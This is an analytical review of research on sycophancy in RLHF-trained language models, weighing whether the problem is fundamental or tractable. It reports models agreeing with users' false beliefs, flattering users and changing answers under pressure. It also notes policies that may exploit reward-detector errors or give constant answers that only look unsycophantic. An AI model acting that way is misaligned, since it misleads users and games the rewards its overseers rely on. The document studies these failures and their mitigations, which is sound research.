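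If Bradley-Terry fits the raters poorly, $B$ has to exceed a margin for the conclusion to follow. With an average error of 2 percentage points and all probabilities between 10% and 90%, the margin is 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 56% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because raters favour answers that match their own beliefs.

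#### A penalty for agreement

They also derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of every agreeing answer, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is about 0.40 and agreement stays at 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result.

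The penalty leaves the original 20% in place. It also requires developers to detect agreement and know when the user is wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal from the reward.

#### How often rewards favour agreement

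To measure real reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

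Best-of-N made a separate model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. In another comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, so the reward models may have scored answers higher for an encouraging style rather than for agreement. Some prompts, including one that asked for the model's favourite colour, also didn't clearly involve a false belief. The best-of-N result follows partly from the method, because the researchers used reward both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. It supports the theory, but shows less about how often real raters prefer agreement.

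### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested raters more directly. They assembled 266 misconceptions and grouped them by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, a model wrote one answer that corrected it with an explanation and one persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 agreeing answers.

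Crowd workers without internet access tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, also usually scored the explained correction higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, though some of that could reflect a reasonable preference for answers with explanations.

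A further experiment shows how far better judgements could reduce sycophancy. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 of its answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and kept the highest-scoring one. When the Claude 2 reward model scored the answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions. When an oracle always ranked truthful answers highest, the figure was still about 25%, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers to those misconceptions was truthful. Better judgements could therefore remove about two-thirds of the failures in this set-up, but removing the rest would require a policy that writes truthful answers more often.

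Sharma and colleagues also found an improvement that took much less work. They added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it, and the selected answers became less sycophantic. The reward model must already have been able to identify some of the truthful answers it was failing to reward. The improvement needed no new labels, which is evidence that the problem is tractable.

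#### The bias depends on who judges

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Agreement is often correct, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore separated valid from invalid claims by users. They measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

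| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement nearly disappears in one of the three datasets. If it were an unavoidable feature of human judgement, it should look much the same in all three, so the difference suggests that developers can reduce it by changing who judges and what they are asked. The comparison isn't decisive, because the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, and the researchers didn't train models on them. They also counted wins without measuring the strength of each preference, so the sign of $B$ remains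 unknown.

The Chatbot Arena result on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. The larger overall gap in HH-RLHF fits it less well.

If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn from appropriate agreement that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing valid and invalid claims in the data, which would change its composition but not require more data.

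#### AI judges can add the same bias

Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

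They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge, once with rubrics emphasising each value and once with rubrics emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rubrics emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, and each of the 20 values increased inappropriate agreement when emphasised. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it.

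The effect is small compared with the 37.9% rate under a neutral judge, so these rubrics weren't the main source of sycophancy in this model. Still, the experiment weakens the argument for abandoning human feedback to avoid sycophancy, since an AI judge can introduce the same problem.

### Whether larger models are more sycophantic

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, which Shapira and colleagues cite as one reason for concern. In these early tests, users introduced themselves as holding a certain view and then asked a multiple-choice question.

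RLHF can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made a different model less likely to repeat such mistakes. The same reward model can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the starting model and the optimisation method.

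The covariance formula suggests why a larger model could also be either more or less sycophantic. A larger model that assigns higher probability to correct claims will rarely agree with a false belief before optimisation, which leaves little agreement to amplify. But it may also write more persuasive agreeing answers, which could earn higher rewards.

More recent models vary widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Models of similar size also differ. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that a user's stated opinion changed 23% of the answers from SmolLM3-3B but only 10% of those from Qwen3-4B.

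These results count against the claim that more capable models must be more sycophantic. They don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training.

### How far fixes have reduced it

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant to the correct answer. Mytsyk and colleagues repeated this with SmolLM3-3B and 800 true/false questions. On 100 held-out questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 24% to 1%.

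Their own method needs no correct answers. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys:

1. The model answers the same question 64 times, each time after reading the user's opinion.
2. With each answer, it predicts what percentage of respondents will say "true".
3. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted, and a prediction earns more if it is accurate.

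If 70% of the answers are "true" and every prediction is 50%, saying "true" scores $\log(0.7/0.5)$, or about 0.34, while saying "false" scores about −0.51. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, an answer that merely follows the user scores lower on average than an honest one. They don't prove that training will converge on honest answers.

With the method, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But three of the five models tested hardly improved on these questions. For a fourth, Phi-3, the checkpoint chosen by the usual rule gave the same answer whatever the user said, so the researchers chose another by hand.

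A model can also appear free of sycophancy because its answers barely depend on the question. When the researchers rewarded only surprisingly common answers and ignored the accuracy of the predictions, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. The user's opinion then changed very few answers when the model also had to make a prediction, but accuracy was close to chance. Experiments should therefore report accuracy alongside any measure of sycophancy.

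The test was also too small to establish a low failure rate. One failure in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and four failures with a rate of about 10%. The questions were also similar to those used in training. Chen and colleagues tested their sycophancy fixes more broadly, on several benchmarks at once and on another that they had not used in the search.

Neither of these fixes is RLHF in the narrow sense, because nobody judged the model's answers. A developer could still use the synthetic examples during supervised fine-tuning and then run ordinary RLHF. The reward would determine whether the improvement lasts. If the model agrees 1% of the time at the start of RLHF and agreeing answers have 1.2 times the average weight of corrections, the rate will rise to only 1.2%. If they have 50 times the weight, it will rise to 34%.

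### Whether sycophancy returns in another form

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed this to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals during post-training. If those signals came from users rating answers to their own messages, they would be the kind of feedback to avoid, according to the conjecture about prompt authors.

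In this episode, a change in training made a familiar failure worse, and OpenAI could undo the increase by restoring the earlier model. It wasn't strictly a reappearance, because no earlier patch had removed sycophancy. The episode suggests that the amount of sycophancy depends heavily on choices developers control, but it also shows that a developer can release a more sycophantic model by mistake.

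Later tests looked for subtler behaviour. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured social sycophancy in open-ended advice, where models may protect the user's self-image without stating anything false. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, it found that models do this far more than people do. In four datasets, *ELEPHANT* also found more social sycophancy in the answers raters preferred, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

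Social sycophancy could be an older failure that researchers noticed late. None of these studies compared models trained to resist false claims with a control group without that training, so they can't show whether flattering advice replaced factual sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues also tested their method in longer conversations, where it helped some models resist repeated pressure. But they required the model to choose between two answers at every turn, so their results don't show how the method would affect open-ended advice.

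Information about the user can also bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before each message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. When a long, unrelated technical conversation separated the user's profile from the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points above the model's ordinary rate.

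The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Raters also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when users were less open, so training on their choices may have contributed to this pattern.

The profile results look more like an incomplete fix than a new failure. A developer who measured sycophancy only in anonymous, single-message chats would miss much of it, but could add profiles and unreceptive users to training and testing.

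### A verdict for each boundary and tolerance

For factual questions with a known answer, the evidence supports these verdicts:

| What counts as RLHF | No failures at all | At most 2% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the answers | Fundamental | Undecided | Probably tractable |
| A model may judge by human-derived criteria | Fundamental | Undecided | Probably tractable |
| Any reward that people designed | Fundamental | Probably tractable | Very probably tractable |

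The first column has a trivial explanation. RLHF with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a positive number, so if the base policy ever agrees with a false belief, the optimised policy will too, however rarely. The same is true of most other ways of training a language model, so this is a poor reason to abandon RLHF.

Under the widest boundary, the evidence is fairly direct. Mytsyk and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and about 5% of SmolLM3-3B's answers still changed to suit the user. The lowest rate that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in a commercial model was 0.18%. Their AI grader disagreed with people on about 8% of validation examples, so it may have missed some failures, but with a rate this low it can't have raised many false alarms. The companies haven't published enough detail about their training methods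 for us to attribute such results to human judgements.

Under the narrow boundary, the case for tractability is indirect. Suppose a model initially agrees 30% of the time, and all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections another. To reduce agreement to 10%, corrections must be weighted 3.9 times as heavily as agreeing answers. If raters prefer the correction 90% of the time, $\beta = 0.6$ is enough. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, $\beta$ must be about 3.3, which gives the policy more room to exploit other errors in the reward.

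A 2% tolerance is much harder to meet because raters must prefer corrections on nearly every kind of prompt. If they favoured agreement on just 10% of prompts, RLHF would push the sycophancy rate on those prompts above its starting level of 30%. At least 3% of all answers would then be sycophantic, however well training worked on the rest. So the estimate that reward models favour agreement on 30–40% of prompts matters even if the true figure is much lower.

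For open-ended advice, it is undecided whether sycophancy is fundamental or tractable under the two narrower boundaries at either nonzero tolerance. Some commercial models do well on moral and personal questions, but no experiment shows that feedback from human or AI judges is the reason. Graders may also disagree about when support becomes flattery, which would make a 2% rate of sycophancy hard to measure.

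The missing experiment would start from one fine-tuned model and one set of answer pairs, and vary only the source of the labels:

- the people who wrote the prompts
- independent raters with no help
- independent raters with reliable sources and enough time
- an answer key, as a control

The experimenter would train policies on each set of labels, at several KL budgets and model sizes, and test them on new factual questions and personal advice, with and without user profiles. If policies trained on the well-supported raters' labels were nearly as good as those trained on the answer key, sycophancy would be tractable under the narrow boundary, down to the rate that the rater-trained policies reached. If they were no better than policies trained on unaided judgements, that would be much stronger evidence for a fundamental limitation than any existing study provides.

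### The case for the opposite verdict

Someone who thinks sycophancy is fundamental can argue that many people enjoy being agreed with, so a rater who chooses the more supportive answer may be reporting a genuine preference rather than making a mistake that sources or training would correct. RLHF would then be working as intended. To change the result, developers would have to tell raters to ignore what they like, and the more detailed those instructions became, the less the labels would reflect human preferences.

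The successful fixes give this argument some support. The largest measured reductions in sycophancy came from synthetic examples, correct answers or comparisons among the model's own answers, not from asking people to choose more carefully.

The case is stronger for harder questions. Crowd workers became less reliable as misconceptions became harder to recognise, and models will increasingly answer questions whose answers few people can check. The low failure rates come from tests whose designers could judge whether the user's claim was right. When nobody can judge the claim, raters may keep rewarding persuasive agreement without anyone noticing.

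This argument is most convincing for personal advice. A user who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother may prefer a sympathetic answer to a fair one, and no reference work can settle which is better. It is less convincing for factual questions, where crowd workers tended to prefer explained corrections even without access to sources. Raters in Community Alignment also slightly favoured the less agreeable answer when a user's moral claim was invalid, so the preference for agreement isn't universal.

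The two sides make different predictions about the hardest misconceptions. If the problem is raters' ignorance, raters who can look up the facts should strongly prefer the corrections. If they still choose the answers that agree with the user after reading the evidence, better-informed raters won't be enough to fix the problem.
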